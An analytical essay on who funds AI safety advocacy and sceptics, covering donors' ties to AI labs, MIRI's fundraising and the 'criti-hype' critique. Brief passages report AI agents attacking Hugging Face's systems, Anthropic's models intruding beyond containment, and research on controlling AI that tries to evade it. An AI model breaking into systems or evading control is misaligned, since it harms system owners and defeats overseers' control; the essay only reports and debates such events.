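The biggest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

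Coefficient gives far more than any other donor. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who seek or give grants, lists rough totals for eleven funders. On those figures, Coefficient supplied more than 70% of their combined giving in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026. The shares are approximate because some funders give to one another and the bulletin counts that money twice. Coefficient also influences how others spend. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give.

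Researchers need funding to work on a risk full time. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* listed work that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was not funding, or not funding fully, including nuclear security, many think tanks outside the United States, and most of "agent foundations", the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would behave. Other donors can support such work, but on a much smaller scale. In 2025 the Agent Foundations Field Network won two grants worth $244,000 from another fund, while Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was $160 million.

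In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures account for "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and asks other donors to correct the two organisations' blind spots. It admits that it was slow to increase funding for technical research as AI improved, and says that some conservative policy groups might do useful work but may not suit Good Ventures. The preferences of the couple behind Good Ventures can therefore affect which arguments reach which politicians. Coefficient has since sped up its decisions, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator who proposes it.

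The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which rescued agent foundations, distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants worth $34.33 million, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the amount that went to AI at about $29 million. Twelve evaluators estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant. Software combined their estimates with Tallinn's opinion of whose judgement to trust, and Tallinn could adjust the result. By design, the process favours projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that everybody finds acceptable.

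Two of the six evaluators on SFF's main track were Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, the chief executive and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The same round awarded MIRI about $1.6 million. All but $46,000 of this came from a different track, whose three evaluators included Mowshowitz, the writer who thought Anthropic's prospectus played down the danger. So there is no sign in the figures that Bourgon and Soares steered money to their own employer, but a small group of people hands out this money, receives it and comments on the subject in public.

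The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, owes its wealth largely to cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave it in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*. FLI's *Finances* page describes the gift as unconditional and says part of it serves as an endowment. FLI's *2023 financial statement* shows that it received only $21,898 in donations in 2022 and gave $372.7 million to other charities. FLI therefore had little need to frighten people into giving, yet the letter it published the next year was among the most alarming the field had produced. The letter may have contributed to a rise in donations to $4.9 million in 2023, but it was hardly lucrative, since FLI spent more than $16 million that year.

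### An appeal for money

MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years in December 2025, and its appeal combined a warning of extinction with a request for money. MIRI (2025) quoted the central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. They wrote that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, and that they were "not exaggerating for effect". The appeal said the next few years might be a crucial window and asked for $6 million by 31 December. SFF would match other donors' gifts up to $1.6 million.

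Charities of all kinds use deadlines and matching grants. MIRI is unusual because it claims to benefit every human being, which no hospital or famine charity can do, and because nobody can disprove the claim before the deadline. A donor who accepts the claim will find almost any other gift hard to justify. A charity in this position therefore has an incentive to state its claim as strongly as possible, whether or not MIRI acted on that incentive.

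The rest of the appeal was more restrained than one would expect if MIRI had wanted only to alarm its readers. MIRI disclosed that it would have $10 million in reserve even without donations, enough for fifteen months at its projected budget of $8 million a year. It also said that it would make no net income from the book, which had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, 71% of it on or after Christmas Day and nearly a third on 31 December. Donations to American charities usually rise then because donors want to deduct them from that year's taxes, so the timing is weak evidence of whether fear of extinction moved them. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz's gift was more than five times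 the December drive's total, so convincing him was worth far more to MIRI than any wording of its public appeal could have been.

MIRI's history does not suggest that it adapts its message to its donors. It spent about two decades on technical research before turning to public warnings, and it said in its 2025 fundraising appeal that it didn't know how many of its earlier funders would pay for the new work. It had planned to raise money a year earlier but held no fundraiser after finding that it still had more than two years of reserves (MIRI, 2024). An organisation that shaped its claims to maximise its income would probably have asked for money anyway.

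Authors and editors have their own reasons to prefer the starkest version of a claim. A book whose title gave a one-in-five chance of extinction would have been harder to sell than *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Maxwell's article on Hubinger gave the 10% figure in its headline and Hubinger's calmer view of current systems only in the text. A stark book may earn its writers little money and still bring them an audience. MIRI reports that millions of people have seen interviews with Soares and Yudkowsky, and that members of Congress have said their book influenced them.

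### Standing in a small field

Many people who work on AI safety belong to, or have friends in, effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar donated. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. That count comes from Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, which discloses that its publisher takes money from Coefficient.

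Someone can spend a whole career in AI safety among people who agree on the basics. A student may take an introductory course from BlueDot Impact and then a research programme at MATS, both of which Coefficient funds. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies. Their later employers, reviewers and funders will often be people they met along the way.

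People in this community argue constantly and in public about strategy, including whether to work for AI labs, whether to seek a pause and how much time is left. They can hold unpopular views on any of these questions and keep their jobs. They would risk much more by concluding that AI is an ordinary technology with ordinary risks, because their grants, jobs and many of their friendships depend on the opposite belief. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the movement's own forum, warns that talented people may avoid a field with a "party line" and one dominant funder.

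But Coefficient also funds some work that could cast doubt on its own premises. It is giving $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which measures how fast AI is improving and would be among the first to notice if progress stalled.

### Donors with shares in the labs

Much of safety advocates' money comes from people who helped to finance the AI industry. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in May 2021, worth $124 million, it named Tallinn as the lead investor. Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures, also took part. All four now appear among the main funders of AI safety, in person or through their foundations. The sums below come from the *Bulletin*. Its 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own because it covers a different set of grants.

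| Funder | Source of money | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Tie to an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400M | $1B | Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60M | $350M | Varies with the donor |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | Owns a large part of OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Its own funds | $30M | $100M | Invested in Anthropic in 2021 |
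| SFF | Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M | Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 round |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | Eric Schmidt invested in Anthropic in 2021 |

Funders with a past or present tie of this kind account for nearly four-fifths of what the *Bulletin* expects its eleven funders to give in 2026. Some of the investors may have sold their shares since. Moskovitz and Tuna moved theirs to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). They have not named the nonprofit. The transfer removes their private gain, but whatever cause the nonprofit supports will still have more money if Anthropic's shares rise.

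The labs also fund safety research directly. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million with several philanthropists, including Tallinn.

Far larger sums may follow. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of the November 2026 share offering. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would exceed all that Coefficient expects to commit to the field in 2026. Employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic matches their gifts. But staff cannot transfer most of their shares until spring 2027, and Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

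The prospect of this money is already changing the field. Coefficient says it is expanding its grantees now partly because of a "potential wave" of new donations, which it wants them to be ready to spend well. These organisations used to gain mainly when people believed that AI was dangerous. If they come to depend on Anthropic shares, they will also gain when investors believe that AI is powerful and profitable. MIRI wants a treaty that stops the development of more capable models, which could eliminate much of the money that other safety organisations hope to receive.

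Critics within the movement expect this money to make advocates gentler. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. A commenter quoted in Transformer predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holden Karnofsky's ties illustrate the concern. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and works at Anthropic, where he led the latest revision of its safety policy. He has argued for measures that let companies reduce risk without slowing down. He has also noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. That is an obvious problem for any evaluator, though METR, one of the best known, refuses money from AI companies and their executives.

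Coefficient's largest recent grants do favour research that the labs can use. Besides the $160 million for Resolution, it has recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which develops ways to keep control of AI systems that try to evade it. Laboratory work costs more than campaigning, so this pattern doesn't prove that Coefficient is protecting Anthropic. Moskovitz's $10 million for MIRI doesn't fit Elmore's theory well, since MIRI wants to stop Anthropic's main business. But his fortune comes mainly from Facebook, so he could more easily afford to fund Anthropic's opponents than an employee who owns little besides Anthropic shares.

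Agreement between safety advocates and AI labs is less informative because the two share donors, friends and former employers. When Coxon resigned, Sacks suspected that they were coordinating their warnings, but these ties do not show that they were. Still, when Anthropic and a safety group funded by its early investors both say that superintelligence is near, both statements come from the same circle of people. FLI, which refuses donations from large technology companies, is more independent in this respect, though it depended heavily on one cryptocurrency investor's gift.

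### Panic as a business

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, set out the case against advocates in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* in 2023. She accused Altman of using fear to market OpenAI's products, but considered him less bad than people who sell the panic itself. Her main examples were Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. In her account, they invent a scenario in which AI destroys humanity, offer no evidence for it, present themselves as among the few who can prevent it, and ask frightened people for support. She called this "Panic-as-a-Business". Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" extends the accusation to a network of donors, charities and officials.

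Weiss-Blatt was right to ask who pays, but one of her answers shows the need for care. She traced FLI's mission to Elon Musk and attributed its views to his fear of AI. His foundation supplied €3.5 million of FLI's €4 million budget for 2021 and was, she wrote, by far its biggest donor. But Buterin's gift that year was worth more than a hundred times as much, so FLI did rely on one rich man, as she suspected, but he was Buterin rather than Musk.

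Advocates usually reply that anyone who wanted money would work for an AI company. MIRI spent about $7.1 million on its entire operation in 2025, while the pledge by Anthropic's founders implies that each of them owns, on average, $20 billion of the company's shares. Coxon told Mills that he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have begun to vest. But this reply works only for people the labs would hire, such as engineers and researchers. A campaigner or policy writer may have no better-paid alternative, and some salaries in the field are high by ordinary standards. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* listed a programming job at $250,000 to $350,000 a year, maintaining the software that helps allocate the fund's grants.

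The other reply is that many advocates would lose their jobs if they got what they are asking for. If governments stopped the race to superintelligence, donors would have less reason to fund research on how to survive it, and journalists would lose interest. This is a good defence of MIRI and PauseAI, but a much weaker one of organisations that want compulsory testing, audits or inspectors inside the labs, since those rules would create steady work for people with their skills. Even a halt would need experts to verify it, though probably fewer than the field employs now.

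The word "industrial" also overstates the network's size. The *Bulletin* expects giving to total about $1.8 billion in 2026, roughly a tenth of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone. Coefficient estimated that donors spent about twenty times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024. In politics, however, safety groups had become a major source of campaign money by October 2026, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Sacks is describing a real and growing network, but it is still small beside the industry he invests in.

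### What sceptics stand to gain

In December 2024, Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, checked the public statements of the heads of the largest technology companies for The Obsolete Newsletter. Musk was the only serving chief who had said plainly that AI might cause human extinction, which suggests that alarm about extinction is not simply good for business. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the danger overhyped. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about machines as capable as people, though in the same period he described AI as potentially bigger than the industrial revolution. These executives wanted the public to believe that AI was unprecedentedly powerful but that its dangers could be managed.

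Huang of Nvidia told a *New Yorker* writer in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwave ovens work. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Given that rise, his customers and shareholders presumably did not think the comparison applied to what AI can do. Lovely also had an interest, because he was writing a book about the race to build superintelligence, but anyone can check the quotations.

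Altman's statements are harder to explain by a single motive. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By 2023 he said that people would not go extinct and that the future would be great. In September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's warning. Lovely suggests that pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators encouraged the calmer tone as OpenAI grew, though he acknowledges that Altman may have changed his mind.

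Investors who oppose regulation often ask for more evidence before governments act. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. Asking about marginal risk is sensible for any regulator, but it also suits his firm, because someone can always delay new rules by asking for another study.

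Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, was chief AI scientist at Meta when he compared fear of AI to "an apocalyptic religion" in 2023. He left at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which works on "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves. LeCun has long held that language models, the kind of AI that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, cannot reach human intelligence. His company gains if investors believe this, but he was already arguing it when Meta was spending heavily on language models, so the idea cannot have come from his company. He does not think AI is ordinary, either, since he expects machines to become very intelligent by the route his company has chosen.

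Sceptical authors have the same kind of stake as Yudkowsky and Soares. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) and a newsletter now called *AI as Normal Technology*. If events showed that AI was not normal, they would have to abandon their best-known thesis. Weiss-Blatt, who criticises panic as a business, writes a newsletter called *AI Panic* and would need a new subject if public alarm about AI subsided. Her article divides people sharply into doomers and the sane, which suggests that readers reward certainty from sceptics too.

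Huang and the Princeton authors both doubt that AI will kill everyone, but their interests differ. Huang gains if customers think AI will transform the economy quickly, while the authors gain if it turns out to spread slowly. Listeners have somewhat more reason to take notice when people with opposed interests agree about the danger than when a chip maker and its investors do.

### Undisclosed ties in a policy paper

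Readers can allow for an author's financial interest only if they know about it. In 2024 seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research. The others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Together AI, Databricks, Anyscale and :probabl, all of which future AI rules might affect. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were expressing personal views, but it did not name the companies.

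This was a failure of disclosure. The article gave political advice under university affiliations, and legislators might well have read it differently had they known that nearly a third of its authors also had commercial roles in AI. But the omission does not establish whether the advice was bad. The other twelve authors signed the same text, and Casper and colleagues themselves caution against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one campaign.

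They also argue that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess which concern AI. One comes from testimony on smoking in 1965, another from a paper on climate change in 1990, and the third from a letter that members of Congress sent in 2024 about California's AI bill. The passages do sound alike, but people use the same words whether they face a weak case for regulation or want to obstruct a strong one, so the resemblance does not show whether the case for regulating AI is strong. They make a better argument about incentives to look for evidence. If companies do not have to report what they find, and governments will not act without findings, the evidence that everybody is waiting for may never appear.

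In March 2026 Transformer found that three safety organisations, MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and FAR AI, had no published policies on conflicts of interest arising from donations by employees of leading labs. Some researchers have ties on both sides. Percy Liang of Stanford, a co-founder of Together AI, was one of the five authors whose companies the 2024 article left out. He had also received support from Open Philanthropy to create Cybench, a test of how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks.

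## The criti-hype critique of warnings about AI

People can promote a technology without owning shares in it or taking money from its makers. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, argued that many critics do this by accident. He called this *criti-hype*, which *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma, 2024) describes as criticism that needs the hype around a technology and also feeds it.

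Criti-hype starts with a promoter who claims extraordinary power for a product, such as the ability to tell what people feel or change what they believe. A critic accepts the claim without testing it but presents the power as dangerous. Journalists report the promise and the threat as two sides of a debate, which leaves readers wondering only whether the power will do good or harm. The promoter gains credibility, because even an opponent seems to vouch for the product. Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt article draws a parallel with the alarm over disinformation on Facebook, which supported the company's sales pitch to advertisers by implying that Facebook could easily change people's minds.

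Critics also stand to gain from hype. In 2024 Vinsel complained that scholars who say they care about suffering prefer to study "barely existing" technologies. The education researcher Neil Selwyn agrees in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, and adds that writing about the latest hyped product quickly brings citations, book contracts and grants. Vinsel wants researchers to start with people's troubles, such as unsafe housing or insecure work, and only then ask what part technology plays. He praises Julia Ticona, who found workers in insecure jobs to interview at phone shops and petrol stations. They talked less about lacking technology than about the harm of depending on it in an unfair labour market.

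### Wishful worries and speculative ethics

The historian David Brock calls the fears that criti-hype spreads "wishful worries", meaning problems that it would be nice to have, and contrasts them with the "actual agonies" of the present. Someone who worries about how people will fill their days once robots do all the work assumes that engineers can build those robots. The phrase fits extinction less well, since extinction would not be a nice problem to have. But an AI company might still like people to think it could build something powerful enough to cause it.

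In 2007, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a related argument about nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Ethicists were then debating what people should do if the new science conquered ageing or merged brains with machines. Nordmann objected that people making such arguments start with a possibility and then treat it as a fact. It is reasonable to say that if medicine could make people immortal, withholding the treatment might amount to murder. But the people he criticised forget the "if" and accuse anyone who doubts that immortality is coming of letting people die. He called this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". He also thought ethical concern was too scarce to waste on incredible futures.

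Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply both ideas to the debate about AI. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. One paper assumed that AI would develop motives as it became aware of its own mortality. However, they searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, although they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Their review is therefore better evidence about the journals than about the whole case for concern.

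*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on risk, rejects the idea that a danger must be proven before it deserves attention. It replies to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The article defends the ordinary risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Nordmann's readers might object that anyone could then claim attention by imagining a large enough disaster. That objection is fair if there is no evidence that the imagined conditions will occur, but once some of the necessary capabilities exist, people have some basis for estimating the probability.

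### Software that reads faces

Emotion-recognition software is the clearest example of the harm criti-hype can do. Companies including Amazon and Microsoft have offered programs that they claim can detect emotions, and Sharma cites a forecast that the world market will exceed $70 billion by 2030. In 2018 the European Union began using a border system meant to detect lies from travellers' fleeting expressions. Much of this work depends on Basic Emotion Theory, the idea that each inner feeling has a uniform outward sign. But psychologists have repeatedly found that people in different cultures show feelings differently, and that the same person may scowl from anger or from concentration.

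In 2021 the US senator Jeff Merkley warned that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in public places with great accuracy. He wanted to restrain the technology, but he assumed it works as well as its sellers claim. Sharma points out that a legislator who believed him might ban the software only at protests. Employers could still use it to reject applicants for having the wrong expression, and detectives could still use it on suspects. The sellers, meanwhile, could welcome a senator's belief that their product works.

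Something similar happened with the EU's AI Act. According to Sharma, early drafts focused on the mass manipulation of people's emotions, which is a much greater danger if machines can read emotions. For emotion recognition itself, the first draft required little more than telling people about it and protecting their data. A coalition of civil society groups then argued that the software had almost no scientific basis and that rules for using it would make it look legitimate. The final Act bans emotion detection in workplaces and education, though it exempts uses for detecting and investigating crime.

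The campaigners who denied the software's power therefore won more than was in the first draft, although political bargaining also shaped the result. The same argument has had much less effect in the United States. Senator Ron Wyden called emotion detection "bunk science" in 2023, but Sharma found no major federal policy against it.

Opposing a technology by denying that it works also has risks. If critics object to emotion recognition only because it fails, they would have no objection to a program that succeeded, although it would be far more dangerous to dissidents. Sharma answers that no program can succeed, because faces do not contain the information, but admits that many researchers think this obstacle can be overcome. Merkley could have made the safer argument that the software is dangerous whether or not it works, because police who wrongly believe it can spot dissidents will arrest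 innocent people.

### From outside critics to company insiders

Writers began applying the term "criti-hype" to warnings about AI after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. Umbau's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* criticized newspapers across the West for repeating the letter's dramatic claims uncritically and exaggerating them further. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, lists talk of apocalypse or a quasi-religious calling among the sources of the hype about ChatGPT.

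The best-known book making this critique is *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. Bender and Hanna reject both promises that AI will save humanity and warnings that it will destroy humanity, because both assume AI has a power that they think nobody has built into it. They want readers to look instead at the damage AI products do to jobs, health, society and the environment.

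The argument returned when Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), describes such doomsaying in a way that exactly fits Vinsel's term. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, contends that stories of rogue agents and coming disaster win press coverage and impress investors, while the greater threat is the companies' effect on the environment. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, defines criti-hype as exaggerated *self*-criticism that promotes the power of technology.

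That definition differs substantially from Vinsel's. Vinsel's typical critic is an outsider who has read the company's promises and cannot independently verify them. Hubinger works on the systems he warns about. He has more to gain than a professor looking for a topic, but he also has far better evidence than a press release. A warning therefore can't be dismissed just because it agrees with what the company says about its products, since the speaker may have checked those claims.

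Critics of the warnings make three claims, often in the same paragraph: that nobody has shown AI to be as powerful as the warnings assume, that the warnings serve the companies selling AI, and that they divert attention from the harm AI does now. These claims need separate evidence, because a warning could be true and still help those companies and divert attention from present harm.

### Whether the capability is unproven

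Much of what the public heard in September 2026 deserved this complaint. Coxon gave little detail about how AI would kill everyone, and no outsider could check Hubinger's figure of 10%. Jones is right that many journalists passed on round numbers without asking for evidence. Fortune (2026) thought Coxon's message was valuable but could have been more so, partly because it gave so few details. Someone who knows only that an insider is frightened has about as little evidence as a buyer of emotion-recognition software who has seen only the brochure.

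This gets worse the further ahead a forecast looks. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for promises that reach so far into an undefined future that nobody can verify them now. The term was meant for promises of machines that match people at every intellectual task, but it also suits some predictions of doom. Hubinger's forecast has a date, but if the worst happens, nobody will be left to confirm it. Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months is easier to test. Even so, a year without a takeover would not quite refute him, because agents might be able to take over the internet without doing so.

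The critique fails when people other than the seller can observe the capability. Hugging Face did not have to rely on OpenAI to know that OpenAI's agents had attacked its systems, and outside testers have confirmed some other claims about what AI can do. Marx's article puts "rogue" and "escaping" in quotation marks, and people can reasonably argue about those words. But even if the words are misleading, that would not mean the agents lacked the skill to carry out the attack.

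Later events have weakened some confident denials. In 2023 the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark that there was no obvious path from the next-word predictors of the day to AI that could form a hostile intent or defeat every effort to contain it. The intrusions by its own models that Anthropic disclosed to investors in 2026 fall far short of defeating every effort at containment, but they make the path easier to see. Jones wrote on 8 October 2026 that there was no evidence of recursive self-improvement. Later that month, Anthropic's prospectus described its models' growing part in the company's research. That is evidence, though only from the company itself, that AI is helping to build AI, but not that the process runs without people.

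*Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, a criticism of the hype debate from the left, points out that calling something hype is fundamentally a technical claim, because it means that a tool cannot do what somebody says it can. Critics who make that claim need evidence too. Opponents of emotion recognition had decades of research on faces. Knowing that technology companies generally exaggerate is much weaker evidence, although Jones gives several good examples of this, including Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would disappear within two years.

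Proof of one capability supports only the warnings that depend on it. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can break into a company's computers, which makes further break-ins more likely. The prediction that AI will kill everyone on Earth also depends on claims about what future systems will aim for, how much more capable they will become and whether people could stop them. Critics can accept that the attack happened and still dispute any of these claims. Jones dismisses the apocalyptic predictions but calls the existential threat "very real", and names rogue AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure. He therefore objects mainly to the numbers and the tone, and he gives no more evidence for his own version of the danger than Coxon did for his.

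### Whether the warning serves the seller

Calo gave two reasons why AI companies might prefer to talk about extinction. Doomsaying impresses people, which he said makes it great marketing, and a distant danger costs little to address. He expected action against it to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, whereas reducing bias, surveillance or energy use would take staff and money that shareholders would rather keep. This was a reasonable guess in 2023, but it fits Amodei's 2026 proposals less well, because admitting outside evaluators and limiting the pace of progress would cost his company more than workshops would.

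Seymour adds that the warnings are also useful inside the companies. If AI is dangerous and somebody will build it anyway, conscientious people have a reason to build it before worse people do. The danger then justifies the work, which helps explain how someone can put the chance of extinction above 10% and keep working on AI. Calo and Seymour both think that most of the people giving these warnings are sincere. Evidence of sincerity does not refute their critique, because a sincere belief can still be useful to the person who holds it. They do need evidence that the warnings have the effects they claim, and share prices in September 2026 gave little support to the idea that warnings of doom lift the whole industry.

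Other critics go further and call the warnings a strategy. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, begins with the tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. In Kayser-Bril's account, AI companies do the opposite and draw attention to harms that have not happened yet. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in 2023 and that none of them paused. He also accuses Musk of using this trick before, when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop plans for a high-speed railway in California.

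Executives' failure to pause is good evidence of inconsistency, but the rest of this case depends on guesswork. Kayser-Bril admits as much when he imagines a secret meeting in 2023 and then says it is more likely that executives simply noticed how well the story worked. His comparison with tobacco is also a problem, because Casper and colleagues accused opponents of AI regulation of copying the tobacco industry by demanding more evidence. If asking for evidence and warning of catastrophe are both treated as attempts to avoid regulation, it is hard to think of anything an executive could say that would count against the charge. Both silence and Huang's comparison of AI with a microwave oven would fit it. Different companies may well use different tactics, but a critic then has to show which company used which, preferably from internal documents like those that exposed the tobacco industry.

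Altman's appearance before Congress in 2023 is a better test of whether executives use talk of extinction to distract legislators, because he was addressing legislators directly. Soares and Yudkowsky note in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, that Altman did not mention the threat to human existence he had described in 2015. He listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects, which are nearly the same subjects that critics say talk of extinction would divert attention from.

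In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect*, Philip Ball makes the broader charge that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. The early warnings of Turing and Wiener count against this claim. David Krueger, one of Casper's co-authors, made the same point to a Canadian parliamentary committee, where he called the idea of a corporate publicity stunt demonstrably false. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he also acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

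In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Academics also gain standing if their field seems momentous, but they don't have AI shares to sell. The survey is good evidence that people outside the companies share their fear. But Alexander goes too far in calling all the stories about corporate motives clearly false, because a company can use a fear that it did not invent and that many independent people share.

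### The distraction argument

The claim about diversion depends on resources being limited. Calo accepts that people could in theory attend to present and future dangers together, but says that in practice money and attention are finite. He points out that the 2023 extinction statement, which many executives signed, called for the risk to be a "global priority", which means putting it ahead of something else.

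The harms that worry these critics are real. Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care, where people unfamiliar with it may accept wrong answers. If so, a warning that makes AI sound all-powerful could do harm even if it didn't distract from anything else.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in formal steps. It starts from the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects, which are supposed to distract people from present harms. They found little support for any of them:

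- **More hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the increase in fear.
- **Executives who dominate policy debates.** Executives are prominent in policy debates about many industries, where they usually play risks down. The 2023 statement also had many signatories from outside business.
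- **Companies that steer discussion towards the future.** Google's chief executive publicly called biased and inaccurate images from its Gemini model unacceptable, and the company took the feature offline.
- **Politicians who legislate for the future.** In 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the one about catastrophes.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they allow for some distraction. For example, removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, so someone concerned only with takeovers might neglect it. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and so has a stake in the answer, but readers can check the examples for themselves. A more serious weakness of the method is that present harms may have received more attention each year and still have received less than they would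 have if nobody had mentioned extinction.

An experiment can get closer to that comparison by showing the warnings to some people and not to others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. They assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, AI's immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times* to keep the style constant. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

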